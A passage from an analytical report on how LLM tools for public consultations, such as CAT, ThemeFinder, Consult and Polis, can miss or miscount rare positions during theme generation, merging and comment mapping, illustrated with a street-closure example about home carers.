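| 5,000 | 1 | 25 | 1 | 1 |

The wording of the prompt therefore matters a great deal. With batches of 50, a prompt that asks for every distinct point could produce a theme about home carers 22 times. If the prompt asks for recurring themes and the model lists only points that at least three people make, the theme has about an 80% chance of never appearing. Real models don't apply such a strict rule and sometimes list a vivid point from a single comment, so the result will usually fall between these extremes.

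Larger batches bring more of the carers' comments together. Many current models could accept all 5,000 comments in one prompt, but the carers would still account for only 0.5% of them. A model that has to produce 15 or 20 themes would have many larger themes to choose from. The Department for Transport splits comments into batches for CAT and cites research that found LLMs can perform worse on long inputs.

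A larger consultation helps at this stage, although it made no difference with k-means. If 250 of 50,000 comments were about home carers, about seven of the 500 batches of 100 would contain three or more of those comments. The theme would probably reach the list of proposals, but that list would be ten times as long.

The order of the comments can also affect which themes the model lists. ThemeFinder processes comments in file order by default. If a home-care agency emailed its staff and a dozen replied the same afternoon, their comments might all be in one batch, and the model would almost certainly identify the theme. It would be less likely to do so if the twelve carers had heard about the consultation separately, because their comments could be spread across several batches.

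### Repeated passes and separate lists

CAT's repeated passes reduce this dependence on chance. The department says it shuffles the comments before each pass to counter positional bias, the tendency of LLMs to give more weight to some parts of a prompt than others. But shuffling also changes which comments share a batch. With batches of 100, the chance that some batch contains three or more of the carers' comments is 48% in any one pass, and the chance that this happens at least once in five passes is 96%. Without shuffling, every pass would use the same batches, and only random variation in the model's output could add the theme.

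The department acknowledges that this method produces many duplicate themes, but finds the resulting set more diverse. It reports that several passes improved theme generation, but does not say by how much or show whether the improvement included rare themes. The extra passes also make merging harder, because five passes produce roughly five times as many proposals for the same short list.

Another approach is to group similar respondents before the model reads their comments. CAT can produce a separate theme list for each answer to a multiple-choice question, or for each type of respondent, such as organisations and members of the public. ThemeFinder can batch comments by any column in the data. If 2,000 of the 5,000 people ticked "oppose", including all 25 carers, the carers' share rises from 0.5% of all respondents to 1.25% of that group. Two or three batches of 100 should then contain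 at least three carers' comments, compared with an average of fewer than one batch without grouping.

Grouping by type of respondent could help even more. If the form asked people whether they provided care and 100 said yes, including 20 of the 25, a fifth of the comments in that batch would be about home carers. But the council would have to think of the question before the consultation opens, and a council that did so would be less likely to overlook carers anyway. Grouping by a characteristic unrelated to the position doesn't help. If the carers were spread evenly across ten districts, separate lists for each district would leave their share of every batch at 0.5%.

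The lists from opponents and supporters also have to stay separate. If the tool later merges them, a theme that survived only because opponents had their own batches becomes one proposal among many again, and may be dropped.

### How merging absorbs a narrow theme

Suppose each of ThemeFinder's 100 batches yields ten themes, or 1,000 in total. A batch of 50 comments contains an average of five about disabled access, and nearly nine batches in ten contain at least three, so most lists would probably include that theme. A condensation prompt with 75 themes would then contain six or seven versions of "disabled access". If only two batches had produced "carers cannot reach clients", those two themes would probably be in different prompts. Each would be alone among several versions of "disabled access", the theme it most resembles, in a prompt where the model's task is to combine similar themes.

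Each further round adds another chance for a proposal to be merged with others. If each round reduces the list to a quarter of its length, 1,000 themes become 250, then 63, then 16 after three rounds, and the compulsory final round is the fourth. A proposal with an 80% chance of staying separate in each round has a 41% chance of staying separate through all four.

Later stages cannot undo a merge because they receive only the merged title and description. A good description might read "disabled access, including visits from home carers", so an official would at least know that the point exists. But the model may delete the last five words during refinement to make the description clearer. Even if it keeps them, mapping counts all 500 comments under one theme, so the report cannot show how many people wrote about home carers.

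ThemeFinder also has an optional function that groups the themes into a hierarchy, with a default target of ten. It returns only "significant" themes unless the user asks for all of them, and the default threshold is 10%. If the threshold is a percentage of comments, a theme would need 500 of the 5,000, so even "disabled access" would only just qualify.

A record of every merge lets an official reverse the bad ones. CAT's audit trail includes the LLM's reason for each theme and merge. Users told the department they liked being able to trace the final themes back to the initial proposals. In the street-closure case, an official could open "disabled access", find "carers cannot reach clients" among its components and restore it as a separate theme before mapping starts.

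Such a record is harder to obtain from ThemeFinder. According to the package page, the main function also returns results from intermediate steps, but the API reference lists only the refined themes, the mapping, the detailed comments and any mapping failures. Developers who want the original proposals have to run each stage separately and save the results. They would also need to record which proposals went into each merged theme, because the saved lists don't show this.

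With 1,000 proposals and 30 final themes, each final theme combines about 33 proposals on average, and officials won't read all of them for every question. They could start with proposals that came from only one or two batches and ended up in a large theme, since those are the most likely to contain a rare position that was merged. Officials can't use the record to find a theme the model never proposed.

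The department has also suggested that an LLM could check whether a merged list meets the criteria for merging and redo the merge if it doesn't. This would keep the home carers' reason on the list only if the criteria ruled out combining different reasons for the same stance.

### When the topic list comes before the claims

The version of Talk to the City that Turan and McKenzie describe writes its topics and subtopics before it extracts claims. If no subtopic covers home carers, the tool has to file their claims under "disabled access" or leave them out, as ThemeFinder's mapping would. Unlike ThemeFinder, Talk to the City keeps the claims as a separate layer. A reader who opens "disabled access" could find "carers cannot reach clients" as a claim with its own quotations, whereas a ThemeFinder theme links directly to 500 whole comments.

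This makes a broad list of topics less damaging if the tool extracts the claim and does not later merge it with a more common one. It doesn't help a reader who looks only at the topic titles. A user could also add "home carers" to the list before the tool extracts the claims, but only if they already knew about the carers.

### How broad a theme should be

The number of themes depends partly on what counts as a theme. In *MIMDE*, Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues (2024) distinguish themes from "insights", which are specific and useful to someone with a particular goal. For a question about the voting age, their example of a theme is "Taxes and vote eligibility", and the corresponding insight is "Anyone that pays taxes should be allowed to vote". The insight is close to a position, while the theme would also cover people who think paying tax has nothing to do with voting.

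A bad merge is easier to notice when themes are written as full sentences. An official could read the title "disabled access" without suspecting that the theme includes comments from home carers. If the title were "Disabled residents need to reach the street by car", the 25 comments from home carers who drive to their clients would clearly not belong.

Longer lists also have drawbacks. *In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026) analysed descriptions of race, gender and sexual orientation from 1,004 people in the United States. The method converts each answer into an embedding, uses a small neural network (a sparse autoencoder) to separate the embedding into recurring patterns, and asks an LLM to name each pattern rather than merge proposed themes. The researchers chose 32 themes per question. Increasing the number to 64 revealed some additional patterns but also produced many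 duplicates.

Wang and colleagues also tried three established methods, including TopicGPT, in which an LLM writes the list of topics. They found that these methods tended to produce themes that were too broad, too rare or confined to one of the standard identity categories. A theme too rare for a statistical analysis of 1,004 people may be what a council needs to know about, so a consultation team should not automatically use the same number of themes as a survey researcher.

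*Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) compared how a human annotator and an LLM pipeline grouped codes, or short labels, from 291 segments of text into themes. The human produced 19 themes with an average of 21 codes each, and the pipeline produced ten with an average of 47. The pipeline's median was only 29, so a few very large themes held many of the codes. The researchers suggest that the themes the model created first influenced where it put later codes, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a rare position is at a disadvantage when it first appears after the main themes are in place.

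By contrast, the experts who reviewed an LLM's themes in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (2025), a study of software-engineering research, thought the model had divided the material too finely. They wanted to make one theme a subtheme of another because the two overlapped. This would keep the narrower point visible, which an ordinary merge would not.

The Department for Transport consulted social researchers on how CAT should define a theme and how broad a theme should be. It intends to explore a hierarchy like Kouchou-AI's, with subthemes, themes and overarching themes. In the meantime, the model could be prompted to merge two themes only if the same change to the proposal would satisfy both groups of respondents. The exemption for cars with a disabled passenger would not satisfy both, so the model should keep those themes apart. This rule is untested and would work less well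 for questions that aren't about a specific proposal.

### What CAT's blind test measured

The Department for Transport measured how many themes CAT finds without human help by comparing its themes with those people had identified independently in the same comments. This blind test covered 11 questions, 9,100 responses and 165 human themes. For each question, an LLM compared every CAT theme with every human theme and judged whether the two expressed the same insight. Because LLM output varies, the department averaged the results over five runs.

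CAT found 75% of the human themes, or about 124 of the 165. Recall ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 depending on the question. Precision was 0.50, so half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human lists. (Recall was 0.90 in the live pilots, but there officials started from CAT's own list.)

The test did not score rare themes separately, so it cannot show whether the missing 25% were mostly rare. Suppose 80 of the 165 themes were rare. Overall recall would be about 75% if CAT found all the common themes and half the rare ones, or if it found three-quarters of each. A rare theme like the home carers' would have about a one in two chance of being missed in the first case, and one in four in the second.

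The results for the three datasets give a partial clue. Averaged over the questions in each, they were:

| Dataset | Questions | Responses per question | Human themes per question | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National transport strategy | 3 | 200 | 11 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| First crowdsourced set | 5 | 977 | 12 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Second crowdsourced set | 3 | 1,204 | 22 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

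If each match pairs one human theme with one CAT theme, CAT listed about 24 themes per question for the first crowdsourced set and about 26 for the second. The human lists had 12 and 22, and recall was lower for the second set. This may be because longer human lists include narrower or rarer themes that CAT merges or misses. But the second set has only three questions, and CAT reached a recall of 0.84 on one of them, so the lower recall may have another cause.

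The same arithmetic makes the low precision less worrying. In the first crowdsourced set, CAT's list was twice as long as the human one, so its precision could not have been high even if every theme on it was real. Some of the unmatched themes may be real ones that the analysts missed. For rare positions, it is reasonable to accept a few invented themes in exchange for a fuller list, because a reviewer can delete a theme with no comments behind it more easily than notice a missing one.

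On pairs of themes that people had already labelled, the judge scored a macro F1 of 0.8 (the average of its F1 scores for matches and for non-matches), so some of its decisions in the test will have been wrong. False matches are the more serious errors here. If the judge accepted "disabled access" as a match for "home carers", the test would count a merged position as found. One broad theme could even match several narrow ones.

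A stricter or looser definition of a match can change a test's result considerably. The Department for Transport describes an evaluation of DECOTA, another LLM tool, in which two researchers compared its themes with human ones. The tool captured 80% to 100% of the human themes, depending on the question, but this counted themes that were only "complementary" to the human ones as well as those that fully agreed. The home carers and the disabled residents who need car access might well count as complementary.

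The human lists were also not designed to test positions as rare as the carers'. In the transport-strategy data, a position that 0.5% of people hold would appear in one of the 200 responses to each question. The researchers had also combined their detailed codes into broader themes before the comparison, and might have merged that position into one of them.

It is also unclear what recall a human team would achieve. The department found no study comparing theme lists that separate teams of people had written from the same comments. If two such teams typically shared only 75% of their themes, CAT's result would be as good as anyone could expect.

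### What other studies found

*MIMDE* (2024) is an earlier test of the same task. Francis and colleagues, some of whom also worked on CAT, asked more than 1,000 people five consultation-style questions, including one about a ban on parking on pavements. They listed 8 to 15 insights for each question, using pilot surveys, the respondents' own additions and a sample of 200 responses. They then gave the responses to 20 LLMs. Each model read as many responses as its prompt could hold, listed the insights, and condensed its own lists until they fitted into a single prompt.

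Recall ranged from 0.46 to 0.80. Cohere's Command R+ had the highest recall, with a precision of 0.64. GPT-4 had the best F1, 0.72, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64. Someone choosing a model by F1 would have picked one that missed more than a third of the insights. The models are now old, and the researchers gave all of them the same prompt, which may not have suited each one. The trade-off between recall and precision is more likely to remain relevant than the scores.

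The first crowdsourced set in CAT's test is probably the one from *MIMDE*, since both have five questions, about 1,000 respondents and an average of 12 themes. If so, CAT's extra passes may have raised recall and lowered precision, as one would expect from a method that proposes more themes. In *MIMDE*, Gemini 1.5 Pro had a recall of 0.62 and a precision of 0.82 with the simple method. CAT, which also uses Google's Gemini models, had a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.40. The passes may not explain all of the change, because the prompts and the judge were different and the Gemini versions may have been too.

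All 20 models did better on synthetic responses, with recall between 0.68 and 0.93. The researchers attribute this to the more consistent wording of LLM-written text. Another possible reason is that the synthetic data probably contained no rare insights. For each response, the researchers chose one to three insights at random from a list of 6 to 15 and told the LLM to include them, so each insight should have appeared in 13% to 33% of responses on average. A developer who tests a tool only on such data could get excellent recall without learning whether the tool finds rare insights.

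More recent comparisons also find gaps. In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025), human researchers identified nine themes, while two versions of GPT-4o, one with an added knowledge base, produced six each. Three of the human themes appeared in neither list. The human analysis emphasised emotional distress and personal context, while the models focused more on systems and procedures. The care worker with the hoist could be lost in such an analysis, because her point depends on her personal circumstances. But the study was small and tested only one model, and nine themes are too few to establish a general rule.

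None of these studies reports recall separately for common and rare themes. They therefore can't confirm that recall falls as a position becomes rarer, which is what the arithmetic of batches and merging predicts.

Some evidence suggests that frequency is not the only factor in which themes a model lists. *LLM-TA* (2025) had an expert review themes that an LLM had written from interviews with parents of children with congenital heart disease. The expert found that some themes overemphasised rare, dramatic experiences. One, about the relief of a diagnosis after a health crisis, relied heavily on cases of cardiac arrest, although most parents whose child's condition was found by chance reported more anxiety, not relief. Another emphasised money worries, which parents seldom mentioned. The model also merged empathy and clinical communication into a single broad theme. If other models behave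 similarly, a theme list may include one carer's account of finding a client on the floor but omit the ordinary morning's work that 25 carers describe.

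## Assigning comments to themes: wrong labels and misleading counts

In theme mapping, an LLM decides which themes from the finished list each comment mentions. Even if the list includes "home carers", the LLM can leave the carers' comments out of that theme or fill it with unrelated comments. Either error would barely change the scores that developers usually publish.

### Why good scores can hide a failed theme

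In mapping, the tool decides yes or no for each pair of a comment and a theme. With 5,000 comments and 20 themes, it makes 100,000 decisions, and the right answer is usually no. Only 25 comments belong under "home carers", so a tool that never assigns this theme still agrees with human labels on 99.5% of comments.

Suppose a better tool finds 90% of the carers' comments and wrongly assigns the theme to 1% of the others. It correctly labels about 22 of the 25, but it also mislabels about 50 of the other 4,975. The report would therefore count 72 comments under home carers, nearly three times the real number, and most of them would be about something else. This tool agrees with human labels on 99.0% of comments, which makes it look slightly worse than the tool that never assigns the theme.

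Errors at the same rates do much less damage to a common theme:

| Theme | Comments that mention it | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Reported count | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled access | 500 | 450 | 45 | 495 | 91% |
| A theme in 2% of comments | 100 | 90 | 49 | 139 | 65% |
| Home carers | 25 | 22 | 50 | 72 | 31% |

The precision of a theme depends on how common it is:

precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

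Here p is the share of comments that really mention the theme, r is the tool's recall, and f is its false-positive rate, the share of other comments that it wrongly assigns to the theme. For "home carers" to reach 90% precision, f would have to fall to 0.05%, which allows two or three wrong labels among the 4,975 other comments.

An inflated count could hurt the carers, even though 72 comments look more important than 25. An official who opened five of the 72 at random would probably find only one or two about home carers, and might delete the theme as a mistake. Wrong labels are at least easier to repair than missing ones. Someone could read all 72 comments in an hour and remove the wrong ones, but would have to search the other 4,928 to find the missing three.

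Developers can expose the problem by calculating some measures separately for each theme. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0 for the tool that never assigns "home carers" and 0.46 for the better one. But the main score in the evaluations of CAT and Consult is an F1 score for each comment, averaged over all comments. Suppose each of the 25 comments also mentions one other theme, and the tool finds that theme but misses "home carers". Each of these comments would score 0.67, but if the tool labelled all the other comments perfectly, its average would be 0.998.

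Averaging scores over themes gives a rare theme as much weight as a common one, and the average can be much lower than the score for all labels pooled together. *Not in My Backyard* (Karr, Herbst and colleagues, 2025) sorted 1,702 texts about homelessness into 16 overlapping categories, some of which applied to fewer than 1% of the texts and others to more than 70%. GPT-4.1 scored 61 out of 100 when the researchers pooled all the labels (micro-F1), but only 42 when they averaged the F1 scores of the categories (macro-F1). On city council minutes, which were the most like a consultation of the four sources, the scores were 61 and 38. Rarity may not explain the whole gap, because some of the rare categories, such as racism, are also hard to judge.

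### CAT's blind test and live pilots

The Department for Transport tested how well CAT assigned comments to themes, using the same 11 questions as in its blind test of theme generation. This time CAT used themes written by human researchers, and the department compared its labels with the researchers' labels. The average F1 was 0.75, with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.71. CAT found most of the labels that people had assigned but added many that they had not. F1 ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 between questions, and precision was 0.56 on the weakest question.

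CAT and the human researchers agreed on 93% of the individual yes-or-no decisions. If the published recall and precision applied to all labels pooled, the three figures would imply a false-positive rate of about 6%. At that rate, CAT would wrongly add about 300 comments to the carers' 22. This estimate is rough because the department averaged recall and precision over comments, and because a narrow theme probably attracts fewer wrong labels than a broad one.

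Some of CAT's extra labels may also have been right. For eight of the questions, three crowdworkers labelled each response, and the reference data included only labels that at least two of them assigned. If only one crowdworker noticed that the comment about the hoist concerned home care, and CAT assigned that theme too, CAT's label would count as an error.

In the live pilots, the average F1 was 0.93, with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.93. The same rough calculation gives a false-positive rate of about 1%, as in the street-closure example. But here social researchers started from CAT's labels on 720 responses and changed the ones they disagreed with, which the department acknowledges can anchor people to the tool's answer.

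The pilots also provide very little evidence about rare themes. Of the 720 responses, 600 came from the driving-test consultation, where the researchers checked only the main themes. Officials had approved an average of 64 rare themes for each question in that consultation, and the published score does not measure how accurately CAT assigned them. To check them, the researchers would have needed a different sample, since 100 random responses will often miss a point as rare as the carers'.

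The researchers sometimes disagreed with CAT because it had "read too much between the lines" and assigned a related theme without direct evidence. Such errors could easily fill a narrow theme with comments that don't belong there. For example, a daughter's comment that her mother has carers and needs a parking space might be assigned to "home carers", although her objection is about her mother's own car. In a few cases CAT misread the sentiment of a response, which could lead to an objection being recorded as support.

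Neither of the department's attempts to measure uncertainty would reveal these errors to an official. The model assigned probabilities close to certainty even to labels that reviewers rejected, although the department had expected lower probabilities for doubtful labels. CAT therefore shows a 95% confidence interval for each theme's share of comments, calculated by resampling the labelled comments 1,000 times. The interval measures how much the share would vary between similar samples of respondents, assuming every label is correct. With 72 comments labelled "home carers", it would run from about 1.1% to 1.8%, although the real share is 0.5%.

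The department also compared CAT's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. Over ten questions, the average kappa was 0.56 between CAT and a human and 0.52 between humans, most of whom were crowdworkers. On a question about transport strategy, two of the department's own researchers independently labelled 50 responses. Their kappa with each other was 0.77, compared with 0.60 between CAT and the human labels. One question is too few to show that trained analysts are generally better, but the crowdworker results are not enough to support the department's description of CAT's performance as "comparable to human experts".

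In all of these tests, people had written or approved the list of themes. When the tool writes its own list, errors in the list compound errors in assigning comments. The department notes that the best F1 was 0.45 in *MIMDE*, where the models assigned themes they had generated and were scored against reference labels that used human themes.

### What reviewers changed in Consult's labels

In the evaluations of Consult, people also corrected the tool's labels. For the Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, six officials split the responses, with one reviewer for each. According to the Incubator for AI, the officials left Consult's labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and the average F1 was 0.76. They added 1,671 labels and removed 763.

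For one of the six questions, the evaluation lists how many labels reviewers added and removed for each theme, which makes it possible to calculate recall and precision by theme. Its other figures suggest about 900 answers per question, so the three least common themes each appeared in roughly 1% to 2% of answers:

| Theme | Reviewers' count | Consult's count | Labels in common | Recall | Precision |
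|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven most common themes together | 985 | 927 | 783 | 79% | 84% |
| Theme I | 21 | 16 | 13 | 62% | 81% |
| Theme H | 12 | 11 | 11 | 92% | 100% |
| Theme J | 10 | 6 | 5 | 50% | 83% |

Only four of the 33 labels Consult assigned to its three rare themes were wrong. That implies a false-positive rate well below 1%, low enough to avoid the flood of wrong labels that low base rates might produce. Consult missed a third of the comments that belonged in these themes, compared with a fifth for the common themes, but the rare themes had only 43 comments in total, so the difference could be chance. Reviewers may also have overlooked further omissions, because officials see a wrong theme already ticked but have to notice a missing one among the unticked boxes.

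The incubator's main reassurance is that corrections hardly affected the order of the themes. On this question, no theme moved more than one place. But a theme that is already last can't fall any further, however many of its comments are missed. Theme J came last in both rankings even though Consult had missed half of its comments.

Reviewers could also tick "Other" for a point that no theme covered, and they added it to 14% of responses. Consult had the same option but used it 47 times, while reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Consult can therefore count a comment with an unlisted reason as having no reason at all, and nobody is likely to look for it there.

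Some reviewers used "Other" for negative responses they couldn't otherwise classify, and some had missed a theme already on the list, so not every "Other" was a lost position. Reviewers later felt that most of the "Other" points had been on Consult's original long list of themes, before officials and the software shortened it. The incubator suggested keeping more of the long list and mapping a small sample of responses, so that officials can see gaps before they approve the themes. In a later trial on the water industry, reviewers added new themes for around 12% of responses, according to the Department for Transport's summary.

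The largest evaluation used the disability-benefits consultation, with 125 reviewers and 17 questions. Two people independently checked Consult's labels for the same 17,000 responses in the first phase, and one person checked each of 70,738 responses in the second. The Incubator for AI reports an average F1 of 0.816 between Consult and a reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. It concludes that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process.

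This comparison is less impressive than it looks because both reviewers started from Consult's labels and edited them. Suppose Consult labels every comment correctly and each reviewer makes a careless change to a different tenth of the comments. Each reviewer then agrees with Consult on 90% of comments, but they agree with each other on only 80%. These agreement rates would be the same if Consult had missed a rare theme throughout and neither reviewer noticed. To measure agreement between people, the reviewers would have to label the comments without seeing Consult's labels. The incubator also collected expert feedback on the themes between the two phases, so the lists of themes may have differed.

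The score can depend heavily on the conditions of the review, as results from a separate campaign on the same benefits show. In the first phase, Consult's F1 was 0.46 with one group of reviewers and 0.42 with the other, slightly below the 0.48 between the two groups. In the second phase, it rose to 0.86. The evaluation doesn't establish whether better themes, different reviewers or something else caused the increase.

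Across the main consultation, reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed 6,498. Like the Scottish figures, this suggests that Consult misses labels more often than it assigns wrong ones, whereas CAT's blind test found the opposite. The median review took 19 seconds, which may be long enough to judge the themes Consult had assigned, but a hurried reviewer could easily fail to check a short comment against every other theme.

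### Majority voting among models

To reduce errors, CAT has several LLMs label each comment and assigns a theme only if a majority choose it. The Department for Transport reports that this improved the mapping of comments to themes, particularly the ranking of themes, but does not publish figures for rare themes.

In the best case, where the models' errors are independent, voting almost solves the base-rate problem. Suppose three models each have a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. At least two of them will recognise a carer's comment 97% of the time, and at least two will wrongly assign an unrelated comment to the theme only 0.03% of the time. "Home carers" would then contain about 24 correct comments and one or two wrong ones, instead of the 22 correct and 50 wrong from a single model.

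Models' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, especially if the models come from the same family, as they did in the first version of CAT. If all three confuse disabled people's carers with disabled people's cars, voting will not remove the false labels.

Voting can also reduce recall. If one model recognises 90% of the carers' comments and the other two recognise 30%, a majority vote will find about 47%, or 12 of the 25. The best model alone would have found 22. Voting discards any reading that only one model produces, whether that model invented it or was the only one to connect the hoist with home care.

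An alternative is to keep each model's vote. If one model assigned a comment to "home carers" and two did not, the comment could go on a list for an official to read, without adding to the count. The published figures would still have the benefit of voting, and the official could recover a reading that the majority rejected. The department has considered using disagreement between its models to identify responses and themes that need an expert.

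### Four models and a food-benefit rule

Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) take this idea further in *When Models Disagree*, arguing that agencies should keep each model's label and use the disagreements to decide which comments people should read. They tested four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium) on 1,260 comments about a US Department of Agriculture rule. The rule concerned the range of food that shops must stock to accept Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program benefits.

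In the first experiment, the four models wrote their own labels. For each comment, a model recorded whether the writer supported or opposed the rule, named the main argument in one or two words and explained it in a sentence. The researchers repeated this with five differently worded prompts. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models identified the stance correctly 93% to 96% of the time on average, so checking stance alone would have made them seem interchangeable.

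The four models produced very different themes. The average number of distinct labels ranged from 137 to 237, depending on the model. To compare the models, the researchers grouped similar labels and took each model's most frequent choice for each comment. All four models' choices matched for only 1.4% of comments.

In the second experiment, the models had to choose one of 17 categories that nutrition researchers had developed for an earlier study of the same comments. Disagreement fell sharply:

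| Votes of the four models | Models write their own labels | Fixed list of 17 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Two different themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Different stances | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Najera and colleagues describe this fall as suppression of disagreement. When a comment makes several arguments, models may read it differently, but with fewer categories their labels can no longer show those differences. In the street-closure example, one model might label the comment about the hoist "carers' work", another "equipment transport" and a third "client visits". If the list offers only "disabled access", all three will choose it. Their agreement would look like evidence of accuracy, even though the labels no longer recorded the carers' position.

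Even with the list, the models chose the same category as the human labeller for only 41% to 70% of comments, while their stance accuracy stayed between 91% and 93%. Mistral had the best stance accuracy in the first experiment and the worst theme accuracy in the second. A government that chose a model for how well it separated supporters from opponents might therefore have picked the one least able to identify their reasons.

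The fixed list also tied reasons to stances. For example, "Food access" was a category for supporters and "Reduced Food Access" was one for opponents, and the prompt required the model to copy the stance from the category it chose. A wrong theme could therefore give a comment the wrong stance, which may be why disagreement about stance rose a little.

The 78.3% figure probably overstates how differently the models read the comments. In one example the researchers classify as deep disagreement, the labels included "Reduced Access", "Access Loss", "Access Concerns" and "Food Access", and all the models agreed that the writer opposed the rule. Most officials would put these labels under one theme. Part of the fall to 12.4% must come from removing differences in wording, which loses no information. The study does not separate differences in wording from real differences in interpretation.

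The results with the fixed list are firmer evidence, because the models could no longer differ only in how they worded a theme. They still chose different themes for 61% of comments, not counting those where they disagreed about stance. But each comment could receive only one theme, and several overlapped, including "Nutrition", "Health" and a category for the relationship between the two. CAT and Consult can assign several themes to a comment, so some of these disagreements would disappear if both models listed both arguments in a comment.

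The researchers then compared the models with a human annotator on 40 comments, chosen to include every type of agreement and disagreement. After labelling the comments and seeing the models' labels, the annotator could revise the original labels, and changed 21 of them. Twelve of the new labels matched an idea a model had already proposed, and the other nine matched nothing from the models' first round. For a letter from rural Wisconsin, the models' labels mostly concerned access to food, while the annotator chose "food insecurity" as the broader problem.

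This suggests that model labels can prompt a reader to think again without simply steering them towards the models' answers. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show the new labels were better. Their count of new ideas also depends on how similar two labels must be to be treated as the same. For Llama, half of the revised labels were new under the automatic grouping, but only 30% were new after the researchers merged more groups by hand.

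Sending every disagreement to a person would save little work. The models disagreed about theme or stance for 70% of comments when they used the fixed list, and for nearly 99% when they used their own labels. An agency could send only the comments to which the models assigned three or four different themes, or on whose stance they disagreed. These made up 21% of comments under the fixed list, which would be more than 1,000 in a consultation with 5,000. However, if the list lacks "home carers", the models could agree completely on the comments that most need a human reader.

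Letting the models write their own labels before using the list would reduce this risk. An official could look for a specific label from one model, such as "carers' work", on a comment that all the models later assigned to "disabled access". The researchers have not tested this, and it would still fail if none of the models' own labels captured the comment's point.

This evidence comes from one technical and repetitive set of comments, in which 475 of the 1,260 were near-copies of nine campaign letters. One person annotated the 40 comments, and the labels for the 150 used to measure accuracy also reflect a single reading. The percentages may be very different for a local dispute about a street. These limits matter less for the finding that stance accuracy can hide large differences in themes, because one clear case is enough to show it.

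### Errors that depend on who is speaking

Mapping errors can also distort a consultation when they affect some people more than others. In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) used LLMs to label interviews with Rohingya refugees in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, and found that the models' errors were related to the characteristics of the person interviewed. For example, if a model misses a theme more often when women mention it, an analyst may conclude that women care less about it.

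This can make a rare position look even rarer. Suppose 15 of the 25 carers write in a second language, and a tool detects their point 60% of the time, compared with 90% for the ten native speakers. It will find about 18 of the comments, instead of the 22 or 23 it would find at 90% for everyone. Half of those 18 will come from native speakers, who make up only 40% of the group. If only the second-language writers mention having to carry equipment between clients, that detail is the most likely to disappear.

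The Department for Transport found almost no such pattern in CAT. It calculated an F1 score for each of 3,612 responses and used a regression to test whether respondents' characteristics predicted the score. These characteristics and differences between the questions together explained about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Scores were about 0.03 higher for Asian respondents and people of mixed ethnicity than for white respondents, but this difference did not appear consistently when the department analysed the questions separately or used recall or precision instead of F1.

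The two results are less contradictory than they seem. According to the department's summary of the 2025 journal version, Ashwin and colleagues found no consistent pattern across demographic groups, themes and models. A model might miss one theme more often among women and another more often among men. The department's score combines all the themes in a response, so opposite errors could cancel out and a strong bias on a single rare theme would hardly affect the average. The studies also used different models and very different material. Ashwin and colleagues used ChatGPT and Llama 2 to analyse long interviews with refugees, while CAT processed short written answers from an online research panel.

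The panel included only seven people with no formal qualifications, seven in minority gender categories and 11 aged 70 or over, too few for the department to analyse separately. Everyone on the panel had enough English and technical skill to take part in online research. The human labels might also have been biased, and the test did not cover theme generation, where the department accepts that bias is also a concern. The test is good evidence against a large overall gap between the groups the department could compare, but it cannot rule out a gap on a particular theme.

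In the disability-benefits trial of Consult, reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 4.39% of those from people who did not. Judging by this indirect measure, the list of themes seems to have covered both groups equally well, although it could have missed the same positions in both.

Ashwin and colleagues argue that it is probably better to use human labels to train a simpler model for the task than to rely on an LLM, since researchers need good human labels anyway to find out whether an LLM is biased. In their study, the simpler models made fewer errors and had less bias than LLMs.

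This advice may not work for very rare themes, because a simple model needs examples to learn from. When Karr and colleagues trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on their human-labelled texts, its average macro-F1 was 25, compared with 42 for GPT-4.1. Training it on a much larger set labelled by GPT-4.1 raised the score to 35, but a model trained this way can also learn GPT-4.1's mistakes. A council with 25 comments from home carers would have too few examples to train and test a reliable model, even if someone had already found all 25.

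## Polis-style tools: groups formed from votes and described by a model

In Polis, people can support a point they would never have written themselves. If a single carer writes "Home carers should get permits to drive in", the report can show how many other residents agree. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) reports that, on average, about 90% of participants vote without writing anything. The carers' position can still disappear, because the software groups people by their votes and shows each person only some of the statements. Language models can also lose it when they sort the statements, describe the groups or predict votes that nobody cast.

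### From votes to opinion groups

*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by some of the same developers, describes the method in detail. The software builds a vote matrix with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It records agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone never saw a statement, the software fills the gap with the average vote of those who did. It removes anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements, since these people would otherwise cluster around the middle.

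Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the matrix to the two directions in which votes vary most and places each participant on a flat map. The software moves people who cast few votes further from the centre to compensate for their missing votes. Finally, k-means divides the map into two to five opinion groups, and the software chooses the number with the best silhouette score. K-means tends to leave small groups inside larger ones.

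To find the statements typical of a group, the software estimates the probability that a member agrees with each one:

P = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

It divides this by the same estimate for everyone outside the group and multiplies the result by a measure of statistical confidence. A statement scores highly if group members support it much more often than others do and enough members have voted on it.

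Close to 2,000 people took part in the vTaiwan conversation about Uber, and about 100 of them wrote nearly 200 statements. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 participants and 98 statements remained. The first direction on the map separated supporters of Uber from opponents and accounted for 22% of the variation in votes. The second accounted for 6.2%. The map therefore left out more than 70% of the variation, although some of that was probably noise.

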